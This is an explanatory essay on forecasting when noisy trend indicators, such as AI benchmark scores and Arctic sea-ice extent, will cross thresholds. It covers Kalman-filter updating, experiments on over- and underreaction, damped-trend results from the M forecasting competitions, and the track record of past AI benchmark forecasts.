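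Experience didn't solve the problem either. Officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army's officer school knew that their assessments had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with later performance. Their predicted grades should therefore have had 20–40% of the spread of the real ones, but the two spreads were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

### The readings that make news

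Forecasters don't revise their dates at random moments. They do it when something surprising happens, and surprising readings contain more noise than ordinary ones.

Suppose the forecaster's estimate of this month's true score has an error variance of 1, and the reading adds noise with a variance of 4. The surprise, meaning the reading minus the estimate, then has a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and on average four-fifths of any surprise is noise. The noise averages zero over all months, but a forecaster who reacts only to upward surprises of more than two standard deviations will react to an average surprise of 5.3 points, of which 4.2 are noise.

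Following many indicators has the same effect. If a newsletter tracks 50 such scores and reports the biggest upward surprise each month, that surprise will average about 5 points, about 4 of them noise. Readers who see only the newsletter will think progress keeps speeding up, even if none of the 50 trends changes.

### An update rule

The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from imperfect measurements, gives a principled way to estimate how much of the gap between a reading and its forecast is real change and how much is noise. Its two-state form keeps a running estimate of the indicator's level and slope.

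The rule needs three variances. V_L measures the uncertainty about last month's level, V_b the uncertainty about the slope, and R the noise in a reading. This month's level is last month's level plus the slope, so if the two errors are independent, the forecast of the level has a variance of V_L + V_b. The filter then adds a fraction K_L of the surprise to the forecast level and a fraction K_b to the slope:

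$$K_L = \frac{V_L + V_b}{V_L + V_b + R}, \qquad K_b = \frac{V_b}{V_L + V_b + R}$$

This is a form of shrinkage, which moves an estimate only part of the way towards new data, in proportion to how reliable the data are. The slope gets the smaller share because a high reading could also come from noise or from a level that was already higher than the forecaster thought.

In the running example, let V_L be 0.75, V_b 0.25 and R 4. (Six monthly readings with this much noise would give a slope variance of roughly 0.25.) The level rises by a fifth of the 4-point surprise, from 61 to 61.8. The slope rises by a twentieth of it, from 1 to 1.2. The crossing is then (90 − 61.8) / 1.2 = 23.5 months away.

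The table repeats the calculation with other amounts of noise.

| Noise variance of a reading | New level | New slope | Months to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.2 | 1.06 | 27 |
| 4 | 61.8 | 1.2 | 23.5 |
| 0.25 | 64.2 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 0 | 65 | 2 | 12.5 |

The same reading of 65 can justify moving the date by two months or by fifteen, so a forecaster who knows only that the score jumped to 65 can't tell how far to move it. Even an exact reading would not justify the 5-month projection, because part of the jump could be a one-off gain that doesn't help predict next month's pace.

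Most of the shift in the crossing date comes from the slope. With a noise variance of 4, raising the level to 61.8 while keeping the old slope would bring the crossing forward by less than a month. Raising the slope by 0.2 points a month brings it forward by almost five more months. A forecaster should therefore be much more careful about accepting a change in the slope than a jump in the level.

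The filter's forecast for the next reading is 61.8 + 1.2 = 63, 2 points below the last reading of 65. If the score does fall, many people will look for a cause. Kahneman and Tversky describe flight instructors who praised trainees for good manoeuvres, saw the next attempt go worse, and concluded that praise does harm. When they put the puzzle to graduate students who had studied regression, none suggested regression as the explanation. Someone who responded to the 65 by moving the projected crossing to 5 months away would probably announce a slowdown after the 63, although both readings fit a score that rises a little over 1 point a month.

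The new date also remains very uncertain, because one reading reduces the slope's variance only from 0.25 to 0.24. A 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.25 to 2.15 points a month, which puts the crossing between 13 months and more than nine years away.

### Where the variances come from

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the variances, and some publishers help by reporting an error range for each reading. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, spanned 3.6 doublings of the time horizon, so a single reading that uncertain should hardly move a date if it is one doubling above trend.

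Otherwise, the forecaster can check how much past jumps tended to reverse in the next period. For an indicator with a steady average pace whose level also takes permanent random shocks, the correlation between one period's change and the next is −(1 − α)/(1 + (1 − α)²), where α is the long-run weight a forecaster should give to a surprise. A correlation of −0.49 implies a weight of 0.2, and −0.19 implies 0.8. With only 24 monthly changes, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.2, which is barely small enough to distinguish a noisy indicator from a precise one. The forecaster then has to rely partly on how the indicator is made, such as how many questions a test contains.

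### When the pace really has changed

The filter adjusts too slowly if the process behind the indicator has changed. Suppose the score really did start rising by 5 points a month, and the next readings are 70 and 75. With a noise variance of 4, the filter's slope estimate goes from 1.2 to 1.8 and then to 2.5. After the reading of 75, the filter puts the crossing about 8 months away, but at the new pace the score will cross in 3 months. The filter adjusts slowly because its slope variance of 0.25 implies that a pace of 5 is almost impossible.

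A forecaster who thought the pace could easily have changed by 2 points a month would set that variance at 4. The first reading of 65 would raise the slope to 2.8 and put the crossing 9.5 months away instead of 23.5. So how far the date should move depends on how stable the trend is as well as how noisy the readings are.

Another approach is to treat a change of pace as a separate event with its own probability. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the pace switches permanently from 1 to 5 points a month, the true score last month was 60, and the readings have a noise variance of 4. A reading of 65 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after a switch as without one, which raises the probability of a switch from 2% to about 13%. A second reading of 70 would raise it above 99%, while a second reading of 63 would reduce it to less than 1%. After one surprising reading, it may be best to wait another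 month before moving the date, if the delay does little harm.

Overreacting and underreacting to a change can both be expensive. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, recall that in the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers investing in X-ray manufacturing, took this for a fundamental shift in the industry, and moved significant resources into a technology that did not take over. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, a mistake that ended its dominance of the American market and contributed to its bankruptcy.

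### How people react in experiments

Massey and Wu tested whether people adjust their reactions to suit the noise and stability of what they are watching. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from an urn that contained mostly red ones. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. The participants knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mixture in the urns, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10. After each draw they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and Massey and Wu compared these estimates with the correct probabilities from Bayes' rule.

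The participants reacted to the balls and largely neglected the settings. In Massey and Wu's fitted model, participants behaved as if a 2% chance of switching were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. In the same model, they multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.1 after a ball that warranted a factor of 1.5, and by about 5.6 after one that warranted a factor of 9.

This pattern is relative, and the overall level of reaction depended on the task. When participants gave probabilities, they revised too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings, and the shortfall was greatest where the evidence was strongest. In another experiment, 50 students bet on the colour of the next ball. They changed their bets 42% more often than they would have under the ideal rule, which is to bet on blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable setting, students first bet on blue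 when the true probability of a switch was 11%, on average. In the clearest and least stable setting, they waited until it was 90%.

Mirko Kremer, Brent Moritz and Enno Siemsen used a task closer to reading an indicator in *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011). Participants forecast the demand for a product, period by period. Demand received temporary shocks of size n, which vanished in the next period, and permanent shocks of size c, which stayed. The best forecast moves by a fraction α of the last error, where

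$$\alpha = \frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4/W}}, \qquad W = \frac{c^2}{n^2}$$

This is the Kalman filter for an indicator with no slope, after it has run for a long time. With no permanent shocks, α is 0 and the forecaster should ignore every surprise. When permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones, α is 0.94. Participants used about 0.39 when there were no permanent shocks, so a purely temporary surge of 10 units raised their forecasts by about 4. They used about 0.70 when permanent shocks were four times as large.

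Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated these two cases with 135 students in Texas, and a team in Michigan ran them with 139. In the stable case, where the right weight was 0, the weights were 0.37 in Texas and 0.29 in Michigan. In the unstable case, where it was 0.94, both were 0.79. The errors were a little smaller than in the original study, but they went in the same direction and were far too large to be chance. The fitted equations also show that participants in the stable case pulled their forecasts back towards the long-run average of about 500 each period, which partly undid their overreaction. Even so, Kremer and colleagues found that misjudging surprises did more harm in stable environments than in unstable ones.

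In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people one card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. The decks had different proportions of spades and diamonds, which the researchers varied to make the card anything from almost worthless to almost conclusive as evidence. Participants treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. On the fitted curve, a card that should have raised the probability of one deck from 50% to 51% raised it to about 52%, and one that should have raised it to 90% raised it to about 83%. Participants overreacted to cards that should have raised it to less than about 64%, and underreacted to stronger ones.

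Augenblick and colleagues suggest that this happens because people know which way the news points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Their estimate of its strength falls somewhere in the middle, so they react too much to weak news and too little to strong news. The same pattern appeared outside card games. Basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices of S&P 500 options moved too much several months before the options expired, when the day's news revealed little about the final value. In the last two weeks they moved by about the right amount or too little.

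One monthly reading is also weak evidence about a crossing 30 months away, so the most likely error is to move the date too far. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) give another reason to expect this in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*. In their experiments, people underreacted to signals when judging the state of the world, but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting future outcomes. The opposite error is also common. Bastianello and Imas (2025) review the research in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*. They note that forecasters in surveys mostly overreact, more so at long horizons, but underreact more when the series is persistent, meaning that its changes tend to last. An indicator of AI progress that keeps its gains year after year is persistent, so these findings don't settle which way forecasters of AI dates will err.

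These results also may not carry over directly to real indicators. Participants in the urn and card experiments neglected the noise and the chance of a change even though they knew both exactly. People who forecast real indicators have to guess them, which could make the neglect worse, but they also have more time to think and can look up how past surprises turned out.

### Ice-free Arctic summers

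Satellites have measured the extent of Arctic sea ice since 1979. It reaches its minimum each September, and scientists usually call the ocean ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres remain. The lowest minimum before 2007 was about 5.3 million. The 2007 minimum was about 4.2 million, some 1.6 million less than the year before. Two more annual losses of that size would have brought the minimum to the ice-free threshold in 2009.

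In December 2007 Jay Zwally, a NASA climate scientist, told the Associated Press that at the current rate the Arctic Ocean could be nearly ice-free at the end of summer by 2012. For ice extent to fall from 4.2 million to 1 million square kilometers in five years, it would have had to shrink at more than five times its average pace since the early 1980s, even with the 2007 drop included in the average. The same month, Wieslaw Maslowski of the US Naval Postgraduate School gave a date of 2013. His date was not an overreaction to the 2007 record low, because it came from a model that did not include that year, but he suggested that the recent lows might make it too conservative.

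The minimum extent of Arctic sea ice rose to about 4.6 million square kilometers in 2008 and 5.1 million in 2009. In 2012 it fell to about 3.4 million, roughly 0.9 million below the year before. Three more annual drops of that size would have left less than 1 million in 2015. Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice researcher at Cambridge, told *The Guardian* that the ice would probably disappear in summer by 2015 or 2016. He had already predicted those dates, partly because the ice was getting thinner, and took the new record as confirmation. In 2013 the minimum was back above 5 million, and 2012 is still the record low.

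The Arctic sea ice minimum in 2026 was 4.60 million square kilometres, level with 2008, 2010 and 2025, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, finds no significant trend since 2007, and the minimum was between 4.1 and 4.8 million in 15 of those 20 years.

The 20 years from 2007 to 2026 have the 20 lowest minimums on record, so much of the fall in the level was permanent, and dismissing 2007 as a freak year would also have been wrong. The forecasts failed because they treated the fall in the level as a faster rate of decline. Some rebound after 2007 and 2012 was to be expected, because record years are by definition extreme readings.

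Thoman attributes the lack of a trend partly to long-term variations in ocean and atmospheric circulation. Another likely factor is that ice in the southern parts of the Arctic now mostly melts by early September, and the remaining ice is largely north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter. The ice that was easiest to melt went first, much as students whose test scores rise are left with only the hardest questions.

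The flat stretch since 2007 could also mislead forecasters into projecting too late a date. The yearly minimums in that period scatter by about 0.4 million square kilometres, so 20 of them fix the slope only to within about 0.03 million square kilometres a year either way. Even at the fastest decline within that margin of a flat line, the ocean would take more than a century to become ice-free. But if the circulation has been masking part of the effect of warming, the decline could resume much faster. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which relies on physical models as well as the record of past minimums, judged it likely that the Arctic would be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050.

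## Which ways of extending a trend have done best in tests?

A forecaster who has chosen a level and a slope still has to decide how to extend the trend. Researchers have compared straight lines with other methods on thousands of real series, and straight lines have tended to overshoot beyond the first few periods.

### How a forecasting competition works

In a forecasting competition, the organisers collect many series of past readings and hide the most recent part of each. Entrants forecast the hidden part from the rest, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. Fitting the old readings closely doesn't help much here. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) describes how forecasters long assumed that the model with the best fit would also forecast best, although elaborate models often just fitted the noise.

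The best-known of these contests are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1981. The first had seven entrants, whom Makridakis invited, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021). It used 1,001 time series and hid the last 6 readings of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series, and the fourth, M4, used 100,000.

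The series come in different units, so the organisers need a measure of error that they can average. M4 used two. One of them, sMAPE, divides each error by the midpoint between the forecast ŷ and the outcome y, and averages over the H hidden periods:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_h-\hat y_h|}{(|y_h|+|\hat y_h|)/2}$$

If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%, so the measure slightly favours forecasts that are too high. With bounded indicators, the error can also depend on whether the forecast is written as a success rate or a failure rate. Forecasting a success rate of 99% when the outcome is 98% is an error of 1%, but the same forecast written as a failure rate, 1% against 2%, is an error of 67%. The other measure, MASE, divides the average error by the average size of past changes, so a value of 3 means the forecasts missed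 by three times a typical change.

Any method also has to beat a benchmark, usually the no-change forecast. This forecast repeats the last reading for every future period, adjusted for any seasonal pattern. For the score of 60, it predicts 60 indefinitely, so it gives no crossing date.

The no-change forecast is harder to beat than it sounds. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, recall that it was slightly more accurate than the Box–Jenkins method, the most popular statistical approach of the time, in a 1979 study that led to the M competitions. They report that the M4 winner, a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods, improved on the no-change forecast by 19.3%. On M4's daily series, which are largely financial, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, could barely improve on no change.

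### The damped trend

The damped trend began as a remedy for overstocked warehouses. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recalls working on inventory forecasts for the US Navy in the 1980s, when forecasts of demand for spare parts ran too high and left excess stock. With Ed McKenzie, Gardner developed a method in which the slope fades. The forecast for h periods ahead is

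$$\hat y_{t+h} = \text{level} + \text{slope}\times(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

The damping factor φ is usually between 0 and 1. The first future gain is φ times the slope, the next is φ² times the slope, and so on. The forecast is a straight line if φ is 1 and stays flat at the current level if φ is 0. In between, the gains shrink towards zero, and their total never exceeds the slope times φ/(1 − φ).

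The value of φ can be interpreted only with the length of the period it applies to. A factor of 0.9 a year is about 0.991 a month. For the score that rises 1 point a month from 60, the yearly factor would delay the crossing of 90 by only five months, whereas a factor of 0.9 a month would prevent it.

Forecasters normally let software choose φ. The software tries many values, along with settings for how quickly the level and slope respond to new readings, and keeps the combination that would have forecast the visible data best one period ahead.

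In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested the method on the 1,001 series of the first M competition. The table gives the error as a percentage of the outcome.

| Periods ahead | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, damped | Median error, straight line | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
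| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| All | 18.1% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 8.4% |

Damping cut the mean error by about 10% and the median error by about 5%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a minority of series in which the straight line overshot badly. Changing how the initial level and slope were estimated made a bigger difference. The competition's own version of the straight-line method had a mean error of 22.9%, and Gardner and McKenzie reduced this to 18.1% with that change alone.

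Lewandowski's FORSYS system, another entry, damped the trend in every series, which was a mistake. It had the best median error in a subset of 111 series, but its forecasts fell far below the data when a trend was strong, and the resulting extremely large errors raised its mean error. Most of the yearly series in that subset had strong trends. The Gardner–McKenzie method damped only about a fifth of these yearly series, and across all of them it did about as well as a straight line.

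### Why it works

Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped trend to the 3,003 series of M3. They argue that it works because its formula contains at least ten simpler methods, including a straight line, a random walk and a plain average of past readings, so fitting it amounts to choosing among them. Fitting selected the full damped trend in only 43% of the series when they estimated the initial slope from the first five readings, and in 28% when they used all the visible readings.

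The same change in procedure reduced the share of series with any damping from 84% to 70%, so at least 14% of series went from a fading trend to an undamped one or to no trend. The average error was nearly the same under both procedures, at 13.5% and 13.8%. The trend was undamped in 29% of yearly series under one procedure and 43% under the other, much more often than in monthly series.

McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, also give a theoretical reason for damping trends. Suppose that in each period a trend continues with probability φ, and otherwise breaks off and gives way to a new slope. The forecast that is best on average is then a damped trend, even though no single future looks like one. Under this model, trends last φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, which is 9 periods for a φ of 0.9 and 49 for 0.98. The model also implies much wider forecast intervals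 than the standard formulas give, because the trend could break at any time.

Gardner knows of only one study, M3, in which another method beat the damped trend. The winner, the Theta method, also reduces the trend, extending a straight line with half the slope that the data show. It would project our score to reach 90 in 60 months instead of 30. Castle and colleagues list damping trends and growth rates first among the principles that their experience with M4 supports. But their method also averages several forecasts, so its good results don't show how much damping helped.

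### What damping does to a date

All of these tests score forecasts of levels. The table applies different monthly damping factors to the score of 60. The last column gives the chance that the old trend lasts the full 30 months, using the simplest version of McKenzie and Gardner's model, in which a trend stays flat once it breaks.

| φ | Forecast in 6 months | Forecast in 12 months | Limit of the forecast | Months to 90 | Chance the trend lasts 30 months |
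|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 | 72.0 | None | 30 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 159 | 36 | 74% |
| 0.98 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 109 | 47 | 55% |
| 0.97 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 92 | 86 | 40% |
| 0.96 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 84 | Never | 29% |
| 0.90 | 64.2 | 66.5 | 69 | Never | 4% |

Changing φ from 0.97 to 0.96 lowers the 12-month forecast by 0.6 points, well below the 2-point noise in a single reading. The two forecasts would score almost equally in a competition that tests levels a year ahead. But the forecast with φ at 0.97 crosses the threshold in about seven years, while the one at 0.96 never does. A method with a low average error on levels can therefore predict threshold dates badly.

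The damped forecast reaches a threshold only if φ/(1 − φ) exceeds the distance to it divided by the slope. This means that trends of this kind must last longer, on average, than an undamped trend would take to reach the threshold, which is 30 months here. So φ has to be above about 0.968, and a forecaster is unlikely to be able to estimate it that precisely from two dozen readings.

The score may reach 90 even if the damped curve never does, because the curve is an average over futures in which the trend continues and futures in which it stops. With φ at 0.96, the curve never reaches 90, but there is a 29% chance that the trend lasts and the score crosses in 30 months. With φ at 0.98, the chance is 55%, so the median crossing is 30 months away, although the curve takes 47. A forecaster who believes in damping should use it to estimate the probability of crossing by certain dates, and report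 that instead of the date at which the curve crosses.

Damping also doesn't keep a forecast below a ceiling. With a damping factor of 0.98, the forecast approaches 109 on a scale that ends at 100, so a bounded indicator still needs to be projected on something like the log-odds scale.

### Extending a trend by eye

Many forecasts are made without a formula, by looking at a chart and imagining how the line will continue. People who do this usually damp the trend, guessing below a rising line and above a falling one. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports three online experiments designed to find out why. Participants saw 50 noisy points on a graph and clicked where they expected the next eight to fall.

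There were three possible explanations. People might start from the last point and adjust too little for the trend. They might drift towards the average of the trends seen earlier in the experiment. Or they might have learned from life that steep trends usually slow down.

Starting from the last point and adjusting too little would explain forecasts that are too flat, but not ones that are too steep. In the first two experiments, people drew steep trends too flat and the shallowest trends too steep, and noisier data made this tendency stronger or left it unchanged. The average of earlier trends affected their forecasts. In the second experiment, which used straight lines, two lines appeared in both versions, and participants continued them more steeply when the other lines they had seen were steeper.

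In the third experiment, each person forecast only one series, so trends in earlier series could not influence their forecasts. The 965 people left after exclusions still damped straight and accelerating trends, and their forecasts for flattening series were still too steep. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people expect a typical rate of growth and pull each forecast towards it. This explanation fits the results, but they reached it mainly by ruling out alternatives and did not measure what trends participants had seen before the experiment.

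Damping was an error in these experiments because the artificial series continued exactly as before. The M competitions show that real series often don't, so the same habit might help a sales forecaster. It would also make a projected date later, and more so for distant dates. Theocharis and Harvey (2015), in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*, note that the error from damping increases with the forecast horizon. They found that people forecast better, especially for distant points, if they guessed the most distant point first. That point was only five periods ahead, so this method may not help with a crossing 30 months away.

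### Underestimating exponential growth

The habit of damping trends causes the largest errors when growth compounds. Someone who sees readings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and keeps adding the last gain will expect 20 three periods later, but the reading will be 64 if the doubling continues. Psychologists call the tendency to guess too low in such cases exponential growth bias.

Keren (1983), as described by Harvey and Reimers, showed people in Canada and Israel four years of invented food prices that rose exponentially and asked them to forecast later prices. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis were much closer. Keren attributed the difference to the Israelis' experience of higher inflation.

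The study doesn't show what kind of mistake people were making. They might be bad at compounding, or they might understand it but doubt that prices would keep rising at that rate, which would be sensible with real prices. The gap between the countries suggests that experience matters, but living with inflation could teach people how compounding works, how long inflation lasts, or both. A test could separate the two explanations by telling people that the growth rate will stay the same. Any remaining shortfall would then come from errors in arithmetic.

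This matters for crossing dates because the two mistakes need different remedies. A forecaster who is bad at compounding should plot the indicator on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line, while one who doubts that the growth will last needs evidence about how long such trends last.

### Do the results apply to trends that investment drives?

Most of that evidence comes from business and economics. Of the 1,001 series in the first M competition, 857 were company sales, industry sales or macroeconomic figures. Later competitions that let people submit forecasts have mainly covered operations, supply chains and energy, according to Makridakis and colleagues. The forecast horizons were also short, at most 18 months for monthly series and 6 years for yearly ones. Gardner and McKenzie doubted that any method using only past readings could be of practical value more than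 about 12 periods ahead.

Even among business data, a method's accuracy can vary a lot. In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes compares M4's daily company series with a set of daily retail data. The same method had an average error of 1.7% on the first and 11.1% on the second. Fildes concludes that organisations should use the competitions to draw up a shortlist of methods and then test these on their own series.

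The strongest reason to doubt that damping carries over from sales to AI computation is that the two trends end for different reasons. A product's sales flatten when most of the likely customers have bought it. The computation used to train AI models grows for as long as companies keep spending more on it, and it need not meet a similar limit while they do. That growth could still stop abruptly if the money ran out, but a φ estimated from sales figures would be little help in predicting when.

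The competition research provides some support for this objection. Gardner concedes that damped-trend forecasts may be too low when a series has a strong trend. Castle and colleagues simulated yearly data resembling M4's and compared a method that always halves average growth with a mixture of methods that estimate average growth in several ways. The two were almost equally accurate when growth averaged about 1% a year, but when it averaged about 5%, the halving method's error was 13% larger than the mixture's.

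Damping can adapt to a strong, steady trend when the window is long. The fitted φ will be close to 1 and the forecast almost straight, as happened with most of the yearly series in 1985. With only a few readings, the data can't determine φ, so the forecaster has to take a value from other series and again decide which of them are similar enough.

The history of technology forecasts doesn't settle the question either. Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989), cited by Gardner, reviewed three decades of published forecasts for new technologies and products, found that most were too high, and advised readers to damp any trend they were given. Makridakis and colleagues emphasise forecasts that were too low, such as the 2007 prediction by Microsoft's chief executive that the iPhone would never win a significant market share. Like Alexander's list of failed slowdown predictions, neither collection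 shows how often trends of a given age and steepness continue.

A competition designed for the purpose could answer this. The organisers would choose the series by a fixed rule, such as every technology with at least ten yearly readings, so that they included those that stalled as well as the famous successes. They would hide two or three years of data at a time and repeat this from several starting dates. Entrants would give the expected level and the probability of crossing a threshold by each date. The entries would include no change, a damped trend, a halved trend and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the straight line won on series that depend on sustained investment but lost on the others, the objection would be right.

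The hard part would be finding enough independent series. Fifty AI benchmarks that all depend on spending by the same few companies would rise and stall together, so they might provide only a handful of independent tests. The organisers would also need older cases, such as solar panels, computer chips and genome sequencing.

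## How have past projections of AI indicators turned out?

Forecasters have been predicting AI indicators for long enough to have a track record. The earliest projections put human-level AI centuries away. More recently, the best models passed some forecasts for the end of 2026 months early. Most recent errors underestimated the pace of progress, though the forecasts that overestimated it are also instructive.

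### Percent of the way

One of the oldest AI indicators is based on researchers' opinions. From 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5–10%. Dividing 20 years by that share gives the time needed to cover the whole distance, and the answers Hanson had collected by 2017 implied 372 years.

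The calculation assumes that the next 20 years will bring as many percentage points as the last 20. But researchers' computing power grew about a thousandfold over the last 20 years, so continuing "at the same pace" means that it keeps growing too. If computation keeps getting ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, and spending on it grows with the world economy at 3.5% a year, then after 372 years the largest training run would use more than 10⁵³ times as much computation as GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, or more than 10⁷⁶ operations. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, puts the physical limit on all the useful computation in the history of evolution at about 10⁴⁵ operations. Evolution produced human intelligence within that limit, so it is absurd to think that researchers will need 10³¹ times as much.

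The researchers' percentages may still have been reasonable. A dollar that grows by 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, but only 24 more to become ten billion. After 217 years the investment is 10% of the way to ten billion, and someone projecting a straight line from there would expect to wait almost 2,000 more years.

The answers also vary with respondents' experience. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the same calculation gave 36 years for all respondents but 142 years for those with at least 20 years in their subfield.

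*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer indicator that uses a test instead of opinion. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models came out 29 months apart, so a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. On the log-odds scale, a line through the same scores reaches 95% in about August 2030, two years later than the straight line on the percentage scale does.

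As with OpenAI's two success rates, two scores can't show which line is right. The equal weights are also a choice. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and the total could not pass 90% unless that changed. The date of 100% would then depend on when someone solves that one problem, and the overall pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is weak evidence of when that will happen.

### MATH and the missing slope

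In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, with prizes for accuracy. One of these, MATH, consists of mathematics contest problems, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. As Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the professional forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and the best score was 50.3%.

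The other errors were smaller. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Scores also rose somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate attacks.

Using the log-odds scale would not have made the MATH forecast accurate. The forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% is a gain of 0.67 in log-odds, while the actual rise to 50.3% is a gain of 2.61, nearly four times as much. The forecasters had almost no trend to extend, because researchers had published few results on the benchmark. Erdil argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it can hardly do at all. In 2021, MATH was close to the second kind.

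The record result, from Google's Minerva model, was published on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The best score on a benchmark tends to move in jumps, so a forecast for a single day can be badly wrong even when the forecaster is roughly right about the pace.

Steinhardt's personal forecasts for June 2023 then did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH outcome of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution, and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. The paid forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. They did well on MATH because they did not expect a second jump like the first.

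The outcome also depended on the question's rules. Soon after the question closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but this score would not have counted because the benchmark does not allow calculators.

### The same panel, wrong in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

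Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes for three AI benchmarks and the date of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So their errors on AI did not reflect a general tendency to underestimate technology.

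Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that these rules suited the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

An Open Philanthropy analysis of forecasts on the website Metaculus found that they had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computation and in the number of AI publications. Any judgment of whether forecasters expect too much or too little of AI therefore depends on the indicators chosen.

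### A good year for forecasters

The median forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. They made their forecasts around the end of 2024. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, so the table gives two starting scores where o3 raised the record substantially.

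| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The one clear overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters had reasoned that scores rise quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. The median forecast exceeded the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's later audit of the questions. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, because it estimates that only 5–10% are faulty.

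Some forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest score the test's designers thought possible. These forecasters either disagreed with the limit or, as Epoch AI suspects, did not consider it.

The same forecasters were much further off on indicators other than benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

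### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

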